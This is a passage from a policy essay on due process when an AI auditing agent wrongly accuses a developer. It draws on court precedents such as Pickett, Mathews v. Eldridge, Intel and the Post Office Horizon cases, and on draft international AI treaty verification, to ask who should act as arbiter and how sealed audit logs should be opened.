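The closest software case is the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors accused Pickett of a fatal shooting in Jersey City. The DNA on a revolver did not meet the criteria for traditional analysis, so a private company, Cybergenetics, analysed the data with its TrueAllele software and identified Pickett as a source. His lawyers asked for the source code to check whether the software worked as intended. Cybergenetics said the code was a trade secret.

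Cybergenetics offered to let an expert read its software's code on an isolated computer, under video surveillance and taking only handwritten notes. Any breach would bring an automatic $1 million penalty. The software has about 170,000 lines of code, and its co-creator, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The court used this estimate against the company, as evidence that reading the code would not be enough and that Pickett's expert also needed to run and test it.

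The court ordered access under a protective order. A defendant must show a particular need for the code to get such access. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case. The court found no precedent for terms as strict as the company's. By comparison, a federal court in Northern California has a model order for patent cases that lets experts print parts of the code and sets no financial penalty.

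Eighteen courts had already refused to allow an independent review of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges were not persuaded by those rulings, because the courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and on validation studies that did not examine the code. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies.

The evidence that reading code finds errors is more mixed than the ruling's tone suggests. A review of FST, a DNA program used in New York, found that the program left some data out of its calculations without notifying the user. The court also cited errors in a competing program, STRmix, but acknowledged that testing had revealed them before anyone inspected the code. STRmix (2021) later said that some briefs in Pickett's case contained incorrect statements about its software.

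Testing would matter even more for an auditing agent, because its behaviour depends on a model made of billions of numbers, which an expert can't read like ordinary code. Tarn's expert would need the agent's instructions, the code for its tools and its record in independent tests. The expert should also be able to run the agent on files with known answers, such as a blocklist under several different names. These runs could take place inside the enclave, so that the expert never got a copy of the model.

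Tarn could have trouble finding a suitable expert. Even Pickett's own proposed order excluded anyone with a commercial interest in competing software. If the auditing agent used a model from one of Tarn's rivals, a similar rule would exclude Tarn's entire staff and many of the people best qualified to examine it. Tarn would probably need an academic or a specialist firm with no ties to either company.

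### Who should see what in Tarn's case

In most of these cases, the accused is the party that can't see the evidence. In Tarn's case, the regulator would be unable to see much of it, because the enclave exists partly to stop the regulator from reading Tarn's files. The table shows one possible way to divide access, which is inferred from the cases above and is not an established rule.

| Material | Tarn's staff | Tarn's outside expert | The regulator's staff | The public |
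|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn's code and data | Yes | Yes | A gist, with details for an outside expert | No |
| The regulator's list | A gist of the relevant entries | Yes, under a protective order | Yes | No |
| The agent's instructions | Yes, without entries from the list | Yes | Yes | A summary |
| The agent's model | No | Supervised tests | Supervised tests, unless the regulator owns it | No |
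| The arbiter's ruling | Yes, without entries from the list | Yes | Yes, without Tarn's secrets | A redacted version |

The regulator needs an outside expert for the same reason the defendants in *Alderman* needed to see the recordings. Suppose Tarn tells the arbiter in private that all six jobs belonged to its filter. The arbiter might accept this, but an expert looking for flaws in Tarn's account might notice that one job copied text into a folder that Tarn later used for training. The expert could challenge the account before the arbiter without describing the rest of Tarn's code to the regulator.

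The public can usually learn what went wrong without seeing the files. A ruling that the agent had mistaken a blocklist for training data would reveal little about Tarn, and other developers would learn from it that the same agent might misread their files. The arbiter should be more careful about publishing the agent's search methods, since a developer could use them to hide violations.

The regulator may not want even an outside expert to examine its agent, especially if it plans to use it on other developers. It could reasonably ask for a different expert or a more secure room. But if it refused every workable form of access, it should have to either disclose the methods or drop the finding, much like the choice the government faced in *Alderman*.

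## Which due process protections does a sealed log preserve?

Due process is the principle that a government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. The government must show the accused the evidence, explain the accusation in time for them to answer it, and have someone neutral decide the case. A sealed log keeps the evidence for a hearing, but it doesn't give anyone a right to one.

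### When due process applies

The due process clauses of the U.S. Constitution bind governments. If Apollo Research published a damaging report on OpenAI, OpenAI would have no constitutional right to a hearing first. It would have to rely on its contract with Apollo or on ordinary laws, such as defamation law. Due process applies if a regulator uses a private evaluator's report to fine a company or block its model, because the government is then taking something away. A developer waiting for its first approval has a weaker claim than one whose model is already on sale, because American courts generally protect only what someone already has a legal right to.

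Companies can write similar protections into a private contract. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) discusses a well-known private example, Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Abiri argues that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but can't justify a private company's power to make them. This objection is weaker for an audit that two companies freely agreed to. It would be much stronger if customers refused to deal with any developer that lacked a particular auditor's approval, because developers would then have little choice but to accept the audit.

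### Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts decide how much procedure due process requires with a test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had tentatively concluded from medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled. It told him why and invited him to send more information. He replied in writing, but the agency confirmed its decision and his benefits stopped. Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing first, as the Court had required for people on welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

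The Court weighed what Eldridge stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce an error and how much a hearing would help, and what hearings would cost the government. It ruled against him. He could have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. The agency's decision rested mostly on doctors' reports, and his representative could read everything the agency had relied on.

Tarn would probably have a better case for a review before any penalty, though how much better depends on the penalty. A regulator can refund a fine with interest, much as the agency could have given Eldridge back pay. But it can't undo a year of Tarn losing customers to a rival, so Tarn should get more protection before an order to withdraw the model takes effect.

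An auditing agent is also harder to trust than doctors who have examined the patient. The Court considered how often the disability agency was wrong, which depended on which cases it counted. Claimants had won 58.6% of appeals at one stage, but the Court thought this rate overstated the problem. The overall reversal rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding cases the agency corrected on a first reconsideration.

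The relevant figure for an audit is the share of accusations that are wrong, because a clean result deprives no one of anything. If an agent is right in 95% of all checks, 84% of its accusations are wrong in a routine sweep, but only 5% are wrong when half the cases involve real violations.

Suppose the fine is $15 million and an arbiter who opens the log can catch 80% of wrong findings. Each review would then prevent an average of 0.84 × 0.8 × $15 million, or about $10 million, in wrongful fines in the routine sweep, and 0.05 × 0.8 × $15 million, or $600,000, in the other case. Either amount should exceed the cost of having an arbiter read a few log entries. Courts don't reduce the test to a calculation like this, and under *Mathews* financial cost alone is not decisive, but the calculation shows why a government would find it hard to refuse a cheap safeguard.

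The regulator would also want to act quickly and protect its list. Opening only the relevant entries and having outside experts read them would partly meet both concerns.

However, a log could also weaken Tarn's case for an early hearing. The Court let the agency stop Eldridge's payments partly because a proper hearing was available afterwards. A log makes a later hearing more reliable by preserving the evidence, and a regulator could use that as a reason to punish before reviewing.

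### Seven protections

*Goldberg* required detailed notice, a chance to confront witnesses and present evidence, a lawyer if the person wanted one, an impartial decision-maker, a decision based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and written reasons. The table adapts that list to Tarn and adds access to the evidence and a remedy. No court has applied these requirements to a sealed audit log, so the table's entries are inferences.

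| Protection | What the log supplies | What needs a further rule | What the log cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The files and steps behind the finding | A duty to tell Tarn about them before any penalty | Fair warning of what the law forbids |
| Access to evidence | An unaltered copy of what the agent read | Who may open the log, and how much Tarn may see | Files the agent never read |
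| A chance to answer | Specific entries for Tarn to explain | Enough time, and a right to submit new evidence | Records that Tarn has deleted |
| A neutral decision-maker | Evidence that doesn't depend on either side's word | How the parties choose and pay the arbiter | Impartiality |
| Questioning the accuser | A fixed account of each step | A right to test the agent and question the officials who used it | A witness who remembers the investigation |
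| Reasons | What the agent wrote as it worked | A duty on the regulator to give its own reasons | Proof that the agent's stated reasons produced its verdict |
| A remedy | Evidence of what went wrong | Power to cancel the finding and refund the fine | Lost customers, or secrets that have already leaked |

Written answers should be enough for most of Tarn's defence. *Goldberg* required a chance to speak because many welfare recipients could not write effectively and officials often had to judge whether someone was telling the truth. *Mathews* accepted written answers because medical evidence is easier to put on paper. Tarn can explain its blocklist in a letter and attach the documentation. But if the regulator claims that an engineer deliberately copied text from the blocklist into the training data, the arbiter should hear the engineer in person.

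The right to question the accuser is harder to preserve. The arbiter could give the log to a new copy of the agent and ask why the first one took the blocklist for training data. But the new copy would have no memory of the first investigation beyond what the log contains, so it would be composing a new explanation.

Changing the evidence is a better way to test a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes letting people affected by an algorithm's decision submit altered versions of their own data to see whether the result changes. They would have 30 days to request access and could make up to 50 queries, all to the version of the system that made the decision. In one example, a 58-year-old job applicant changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011. Her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, above the 0.60 she needs, and the employer then has to justify the difference.

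Running Tarn's whole nine-hour audit 50 times would take 450 hours, so most of Tarn's tests should start just before the disputed step. Tarn should also be able to question the officials who wrote the agent's instructions and decided to accept its verdict, because they can remember what they did and are responsible for it.

*Goldberg* requires a decision to rest only on evidence from the hearing, which is easier to check with a log than with paper files. If software records every entry the arbiter opens, either side can later see whether the ruling depended on something nobody had a chance to answer.

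### Intel and Casino

Two rulings on EU competition law show what can happen when an authority keeps no proper record. *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a €1.06 billion fine for abusing a dominant position in computer processors. During the investigation, the European Commission interviewed a senior executive at Dell, Intel's largest customer, for more than five hours but made only an internal note, not a proper record.

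The court held that the Commission must record in full any interview it conducts to collect information for an investigation. The version of the note given to Intel did not make up for the missing record, because it listed the subjects discussed but not what the executive had said about them. Similarly, a list of the folders an auditing agent opened would not replace a log of what it found there.

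Intel still lost on this point. The Commission had not used the interview against it, so Intel had to show that the missing record could have helped its defence. Intel had received Dell's written answers to the questions and later saw a fuller version of the note. It had not asked the lower court to call the executive as a witness, or shown that it had tried to contact him. Intel won its wider appeal on different grounds. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2017) explains that the lower court had to reconsider whether Intel's rebates could restrict competition.

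The outcome was different for Casino and other French supermarket companies. The Commission interviewed their suppliers without recording the interviews, then ordered inspections of the companies' premises in 2017. *The Court sets aside in part the judgments of the General Court* (2023) explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the inspection decisions in 2023 because they were based mainly on information from those interviews. The Commission had a duty to record the interviews even though it had not yet formally opened an investigation.

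Commission staff had written notes of those interviews too. The notes did not count because nobody had asked the suppliers to approve them, according to *The EU Court of Justice annuls the inspection decisions* by White & Case, which represented one of the winning companies. The Commission had argued that a duty to record would discourage witnesses and make violations harder to detect. The court replied that the Commission could make audio recordings and protect witnesses' identities.

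The cases differ mainly because the Commission relied on the unrecorded interviews in Casino's case but not in Intel's. If a court applied the same reasoning to Tarn, a finding based on an unlogged investigation should be overturned, because that investigation is the whole case against Tarn. The signatures in Rowstron's protocol would also help meet the approval requirement, since Tarn's software confirms each exchange as it happens.

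*Intel* is less encouraging, because it leaves the accused company to show that a missing record could have helped it. Suppose the regulator ran the agent twice and kept no log of the first run, which had cleared Tarn. Tarn would have to show that the missing log could have helped its defence. Intel could at least have contacted the Dell executive, but the agent that audited Tarn no longer exists. The audit rules should therefore presume that any unlogged run favoured the developer, unless the regulator can show otherwise.

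These rulings interpret competition law, so they don't automatically apply to the EU's AI Office. The underlying rules may also change. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reports that the Commission planned to propose revising those rules in the third quarter of 2026.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure for the AI Office that would let companies see the file only through outside advisers. Each of six investigative steps would restart a five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. If the draft became law, key holders would have to keep a log past the objection period, for as long as the AI Office could still impose a fine, unless the Office gave up its right to use the finding.

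### Records that nobody could check

A duty to record is not enough if only the accuser can open the record. From 1999 to 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch operators because its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. Horizon had faults that could create false shortfalls. Its supplier, Fujitsu, kept audit data on each branch's transactions, which could have helped the defence investigate. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had seriously failed to investigate and to disclose evidence. In many cases the Post Office had not obtained the audit data, or had obtained it but not disclosed it.

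Many of the accused pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the evidence against them. A small developer might likewise accept a fine because it can't afford to dispute it. When the penalty is heavy, an arbiter should therefore check the log entries behind a finding even if the developer doesn't object.

The branch managers also usually could not tell which fault had caused a shortfall. A rule that opened the data only to people with a specific explanation would have denied most of them access. The draft opening rule for Tarn avoids this by letting the arbiter read the log first.

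The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores from a private company's secret software to help decide which teachers to keep. The teachers could not check whether their scores were correct. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial. The judge said the company could keep its trade secrets, but a public agency may have to stop using a secret algorithm for such important decisions. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

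The district had also warned that correcting one teacher's data could mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score. Tarn's finding doesn't depend on other developers' results, so an arbiter can cancel it without changing theirs. But if the agent misread Tarn's blocklist, it may have misread others. Abiri recommends remedies that correct the rules as well as the individual outcome. In an audit, that would mean fixing the agent's instructions and reviewing earlier findings against developers who kept similar files.

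### Stewart's 168 cases

Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms in 19 countries from 2012 to 2025, covering jobs, credit, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. Of these, 120 had ended. Challengers won 101 of the 109 cases in which they had at least some access to the evidence, and one of the 11 in which they had none. That one win, over a California benefits system, came from public anger and political pressure, not from a successful legal challenge.

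Four challengers received detailed explanations of the decision against them but couldn't see the evidence behind it, and all four lost. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the main weakness of a gist, which is that the accused can't check it.

These numbers don't mean that opening a log would raise Tarn's chance of winning from 9% to 93%. Lawyers often turn down cases they can't prove, and people who obtain the evidence and find nothing may give up before a ruling. Strong cases may be more likely to win access. Defendants who expect embarrassing evidence often settle, and Stewart counts a settlement of at least $50,000 as a win. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and doesn't claim that access caused the wins.

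Stewart also classified every case alone. Reclassifying 50 of them two weeks later gave the same answer on access in 47, which shows consistency but not whether someone else would have agreed. One rule for borderline cases is a particular concern because it may have widened the gap. It counted challengers who could make a specific, testable claim about the system as having partial access, and those with only a general complaint as having none. Specific claims are probably more likely to succeed anyway. The published tables also disagree slightly about the number of losses. One gives 8 with access and 10 without, while another gives 7 and 12.

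The 48 unfinished cases could also change the gap. If every pending challenger without access won and every pending challenger with access lost, the success rates would be 64% and 72%. That outcome is very unlikely, but it shows that we can conclude little about the size of the gap from 11 resolved cases.

A party with full access to the evidence can also lose because a legal rule favours the other side. In six cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access to evidence about the algorithms but lost because Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. Tarn could lose in the same way if the law forbids any training on the stolen records, including training a filter, since the log would only confirm the violation.

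Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups had access in all 85 of their resolved cases. All the resolved cases without access came from challengers with fewer resources. A guaranteed right to open the log would therefore probably matter most to small developers, which are less able than a company like Tarn to fight for access.

### When a court must judge the machine

If an audit dispute reaches a court, the judge may first have to decide whether the agent's finding is reliable enough to count as evidence. In the United States, a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the standards for expert testimony. These include sufficient data, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule would not cover simple scientific instruments.

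The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. Even then, federal evidence rules generally don't govern an agency's own hearings, so the rule would matter most if the regulator or another company took Tarn to court.

A log would help the regulator meet some of these standards, because it shows what data the agent used and how it applied its method to Tarn. It would not show how often the method goes wrong, so the regulator would also need to test the method on files with known answers, including innocent ones.

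Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. The presumption hurt defendants in the Horizon cases because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. It still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it.

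The presumption fits an auditing agent poorly, because the agent could have misread Tarn's blocklist even if its hardware and software worked as designed. A fairer rule would let a court presume that a log with valid fingerprints is authentic, but still require the regulator to prove that the finding is correct.

### Should a finding bind during the dispute?

Tarn needs to know whether it can keep selling its model while the arbiter reads the log. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a strict rule for a different kind of audit in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Independent auditors would question an AI company's staff to check that they understood work that AI had helped produce. If the staff failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work. The company could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay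 in force during the appeal unless it fixed the problem or the board changed them.

The board would rely mainly on the notes or recording of the original meeting, which the auditors would keep in a tamper-proof system. Bodkin and colleagues don't want staff to get extra time to learn what they should already have known. That restriction makes sense for a test of what people understood at the time, but not for Tarn. If Tarn finds the blocklist's documentation a week after the accusation, it is as relevant as it would have been on the first day.

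The review board might be a regulator, an accrediting body or the company's own oversight team, so some versions would be more neutral than others. Nobody has yet tried the scheme at an AI company.

The argument for acting at once is strongest when waiting could cause irreversible harm. If an audit finds that a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, the regulator shouldn't have to leave it online for months while lawyers argue. American law has long allowed such emergency action. In 1908, the U.S. Supreme Court let Chicago seize food that inspectors believed was rotten and left the owner to challenge the decision afterwards.

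The argument against this is that a false finding can do lasting damage before anyone corrects it. In *Mathews*, a final decision after a hearing took more than a year. Justice Brennan's dissent pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped, which back pay would not have undone. A small AI company might run out of money just as quickly, or accept a false finding to get its model back on sale.

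The arbiter could weigh the two risks with a rough rule. Let *p* be the chance that the finding is right, *H* the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the pause to a developer who turns out to be innocent. A pause is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

In the routine sweep, where only 16% of accusations are right, the harm would have to be more than five times the cost. If 95% were right, it would only have to be about a nineteenth of the cost. The regulator should therefore have to show what grounds it had for suspicion before the audit, as well as how dangerous the model might be.

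A pause and a penalty also need different rules. A fine punishes past conduct and usually prevents no harm during the dispute, so Tarn shouldn't have to pay it until the arbiter has ruled. A pause can be justified, but it should cover only the dangerous activity and end on a fixed date, perhaps after 14 days, unless the arbiter reviews the main log entries and agrees to extend it. The regulator might ask Tarn to block answers that contain patients' details while the rest of the service continues.

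The regulator should also keep a finding confidential until the time to object has passed or the arbiter has ruled, unless people need a warning to protect themselves. A public accusation that Tarn trained on stolen hospital records could drive away customers even if the regulator imposed no fine and withdrew the accusation a month later.

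## Who could be the arbiter when the parties are states?

A court can make Tarn's regulator refund a fine, but no court can compel a state that hasn't agreed to its authority. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police to enforce its judgments.

Suppose Tarn's country and a rival have agreed to ban very large AI training runs, and the auditing agent reports one at a data centre that Tarn operates for its country's navy. The report is wrong, because the chips were simulating water flow around a new submarine. The files that would clear Tarn's country are the ones it least wants its rival to see. Neither country trusts the other's chips, and each would suspect an expert from the other country or its allies.

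### A draft treaty with a five-day deadline

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. A state with a concern about another would notify that state, which would have to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as a model, allows ten days for the explanation.

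If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the treaty's Executive Council to adjudicate. It can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council calls for one, the accused state has 24 hours to let in a team that both states have approved.

The short timetable matters because the draft also authorises "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues hope that states will wait for a ruling before taking them. However, the deadlines for replies apply only to the accused state, and the council has no deadline for its ruling.

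The council would also judge its own members. It would start with the United States and China as its only members and act only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites or a ruling against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

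The draft treaty's article on disputes leaves most questions about evidence open. It sets no standard of proof, doesn't require the accuser to keep the records behind an accusation, and gives the accused state no right to see them. It also doesn't specify what happens if a state withholds a file. A sealed log could supply the missing records, but the treaty's technical body should never hold the key, because it must pass everything it receives to both the United States and China.

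### False alarms between rivals

One working proposal for verifying AI computing between rival states tries to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. Devices in a data centre record fingerprints of its network traffic and send only those to the other side, while the state that owns the data centre keeps the traffic itself. The other side later picks some fingerprints at random, and computers belonging to each side examine the matching records inside the data centre. The two sides compare the answers before anything leaves the building.

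A fingerprint mismatch may be caused by a violation, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit, or a mistake by the software that examined the records. The checks won't deter a state from cheating if it can plausibly blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if its rival treats every malfunction as cheating. The proposal therefore calls for tests that identify the usual false alarms before the system goes into service. The two sides would also agree on a series of steps that reveal progressively more and always end with a decision on whether the cause was error or malice. The proposal doesn't specify those steps, partly because they are a political matter.

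The early steps must use few resources because automated screening could raise many false alarms. Under the proposal, software would screen millions of computing jobs a day. If it screened one million a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would raise ten false alarms a day. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspecting two days' worth of false alarms in one country would use up its allowance for the year.

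A log would help with some of these steps. The two sides could first rerun the disputed calculation, since a random hardware fault is unlikely to happen twice. If the mismatch remained, an arbiter could open the log and might find that the agent had mistaken a submarine simulation for AI training. But the log couldn't show whether errors in the state's own records were deliberate.

### Samples and secrets under the Chemical Weapons Convention

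The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, has long had to produce evidence that hostile governments might accept. Its *Sampling and Analysis LAB* explains that inspectors divide a sample into eight parts, compared with three for English food samples. The inspected state receives one part as a reference, and the inspectors use two on site and set aside five in case outside laboratories need them. At least two independent laboratories do the outside analysis.

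According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, any laboratory in any member state can apply for designation, but it must first show consistent quality in several stages of testing. An AI treaty could similarly approve technical teams by testing them on investigation logs with known errors. It could then assign each disputed log to two teams from different countries.

Even under this system, an accused state may reject the result. In 2018 the OPCW sent samples from Salisbury, England, to designated laboratories after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent. The laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. Russia's foreign minister then said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical weapon, BZ. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had put an ingredient of BZ in a control sample to check the Swiss laboratory's work.

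Control samples are good practice, and an AI treaty should do the equivalent by mixing test logs with real ones. To prevent a similar argument, the organisers could publish a cryptographic commitment to the test logs before sending them out, then reveal them if a state later claimed that a team had found something suspicious.

The convention's secrecy rules would need more adjustment. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids inspectors to record information they come across incidentally that is unrelated to compliance. A full investigation log would break that rule, because it would contain every file the agent opened, including the submarine's design. But the annex lets the OPCW keep sensitive documents locked up at the inspected site. An AI treaty could do the same with the encrypted log and let the arbiter read it there, while the rival held the commitment to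 it.

The convention also has a 20-member commission for disputes about leaked secrets. Its rules are a useful model for an arbiter who must read secret evidence, although it doesn't decide whether a state has chemical weapons. Member states nominate people with experience in fields such as dispute resolution, data security and international law (OPCW, 2019). Each of five world regions gets four seats, and the members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

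OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) sets out how cases would run. Hearings are private. If both sides agree to arbitration, each may nominate one member of a five-person panel, and the commission appoints the rest. The commission can order the parties to produce documents, and can order measures to protect evidence at an inspection site. A state has seven days to reject an outside expert who needs to see its secrets, and failing to reply counts as consent. This rule would suit Tarn's country, but a state could stall a case indefinitely by repeatedly rejecting experts, so an AI treaty should limit the number of rejections.

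These procedures are slow by the standards of the draft AI treaty. The accused party has 30 days to submit its defence, and the commission then has up to 21 more days to offer mediation, so 51 days could pass before a mediator starts work. The annex also requires the OPCW to give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. An AI treaty with a five-day deadline would have to clear its arbiters before any dispute arose.

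The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission trains on mock disputes. *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024) describes one in which staff from the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague were to help the members practise. There seems to be no public record of a real case, so nobody outside the OPCW can tell how well the rules work in a real dispute. An AI treaty's arbiters could practise on logs from staged audits, which would at least show whether five days is enough time to read a log.

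### When a state withholds evidence

If Tarn's country refuses to open the submarine files, the arbiter must decide whether to draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the missing evidence would have hurt the side that withheld it. International courts have treated such refusals in different ways.

In a World Trade Organization (WTO) case decided in 1999, Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising exports of regional jets. The WTO panel asked Canada for details of how a government agency had financed one sale. Canada refused, arguing that Brazil had not yet made a basic case and that the panel's special procedures did too little to protect confidential business information. The panel drew no adverse inference from the refusal.

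On appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Canada had a duty to answer. If a state could decide whether its accuser's case deserved a reply, it could stop a panel from finding the facts. The appeal judges said they might well have drawn an adverse inference themselves, but they upheld the panel's decision not to draw one because panels have discretion over what to infer. Brazil brought a second case, and in 2002 another panel found that some of Canada's export financing broke the rules.

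The ICJ faced a military version of the problem in the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, killing 44 sailors, and Britain sued Albania. The court asked Britain for the naval orders for the voyage, which might have shown whether the ships were there to intimidate Albania. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. In its 1949 judgment, the court drew no adverse inference from the refusal and judged the voyage by what the ships had done.

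The different kinds of secret help to justify the different attitudes. Suppose an arbiter thinks there is an even chance of a violation, and that a guilty party would withhold a certain file 90% of the time. If an innocent company would withhold it only 20% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a violation to 82%. But if an innocent navy would withhold it 80% of the time, a refusal raises the chance only to 53%. Navies hide their orders whether or not they are incriminating, so the arbiter learns little from the refusal.

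Yet if an AI treaty ruled out adverse inferences for military files, a state could protect any data centre by transferring it to the navy. The chemical weapons annex suggests a compromise, since it lets a state protect its secrets if it still demonstrates compliance. Tarn's country could refuse to show the submarine's design but would have to answer the question another way, for example by letting an expert from an uninvolved country confirm what kind of program had run on the chips. The arbiter would draw an adverse inference only if the country refused every reasonable alternative. Both states should accept this rule when they sign the treaty, because after an accusation one of them will have a reason to reject it.

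The Corfu Channel case also offers a way to choose those experts. The court appointed naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, and some of them visited the Albanian coast to test whether lookouts there would have seen anyone laying mines. They concluded that they would have, which helped persuade the court that Albania must have known about the minefield.

### Four possible arbiters

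Past arms agreements show whom states have trusted to inspect, which is a rough guide to whom they might trust to judge. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, Uppsala University, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In agreements among several states, the parties inspected each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspected in 26%, and an existing outside body inspected in 21%.

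Institutions handled nine of the 13 mechanisms (69%) for one state to challenge another, compared with only 21% of mechanisms overall. Thirteen is a small number, and the data cover who inspects, not who rules on a dispute afterwards. Still, the pattern suggests that states may prefer to do routine checks themselves but see more need for an institution when one accuses another.

The table compares four arbiters for an AI treaty. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above.

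| Arbiter | Speed | Neutrality | Secrecy | Would a losing state accept the ruling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | Days, if its members already have clearance | Good, if no state controls appointments | Good, but spies know whom to target | Perhaps, if it helped choose the members |
| Jointly chosen tribunal | Months, unless the states agree on names in advance | Good | Depends on vetting after the dispute begins | More likely, because it chose some of the judges |
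| Treaty body | Days if its members agree, otherwise never | Poor if the accused has a veto | Poor if members receive all the evidence | Yes, but a state with a veto can't lose |
| Enclave that releases only a ruling | Hours or days | Good only if both sides trust the hardware | Best, if the hardware is secure | Unlikely, because it can't see the reasons |

A **standing panel** can start hearing a dispute at once, but a powerful state may be able to disable it. The WTO's Appellate Body became unable to hear new appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked appointments for several years. An AI treaty should let panel members stay on until their successors are appointed.

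A **jointly chosen tribunal** would probably have more authority with the losing state, but it takes time to form. Appointing five arbitrators under the UN's law of the sea convention can take about three months. If one side won't cooperate, someone else makes its appointments, which weakens the advantage of joint choice. China refused to take part in the Philippines' case over the South China Sea and rejected the tribunal's ruling in 2016.

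A **treaty body** such as Scher and colleagues' council is better suited to deciding how to respond to a violation than to deciding whether one happened. Sanctions need political support, and the United States and China would have to provide much of it. But council members might vote to ignore strong evidence to avoid a confrontation, or exaggerate weak evidence because they want one.

An **enclave** could examine the submarine files without any foreigner reading them. To avoid trusting one country's chips, each side could run its own machine inside the data centre, and a ruling would be released only if the two machines agreed. That would work well for rerunning a calculation, but the machines might disagree about whether a program counts as AI training, and then there would be no ruling. A ruling without reasons would also leave the losing state in the same position as Tarn at the start.

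A combination would probably work best, though nobody has tested one. The treaty could provide for a list of 20 people, like the OPCW's commission, all cleared in advance. In a dispute, each side could strike up to seven names, and five people would be drawn at random from the six or more who remained. Neither side could then choose the panel alone or prevent it from forming. The panel would use enclaves for technical tests, read the log at the data centre, and report the facts to the council within a fixed period, perhaps seven days. The disputed chips would stay switched off in the meantime, so the rival would have less reason to attack before the ruling.

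The losing state might still ignore the panel. Albania disputed the ICJ's power to set compensation in the Corfu Channel case, and did not settle the debt until the 1990s. A state would find it easier to accept a ruling on an AI treaty if complying didn't humiliate it publicly. The OPCW's commission must keep secrets out of its final reports, but can put the necessary details in a classified annex. In the submarine case, the panel could limit its public ruling to the finding that the chips had not been training an AI model.
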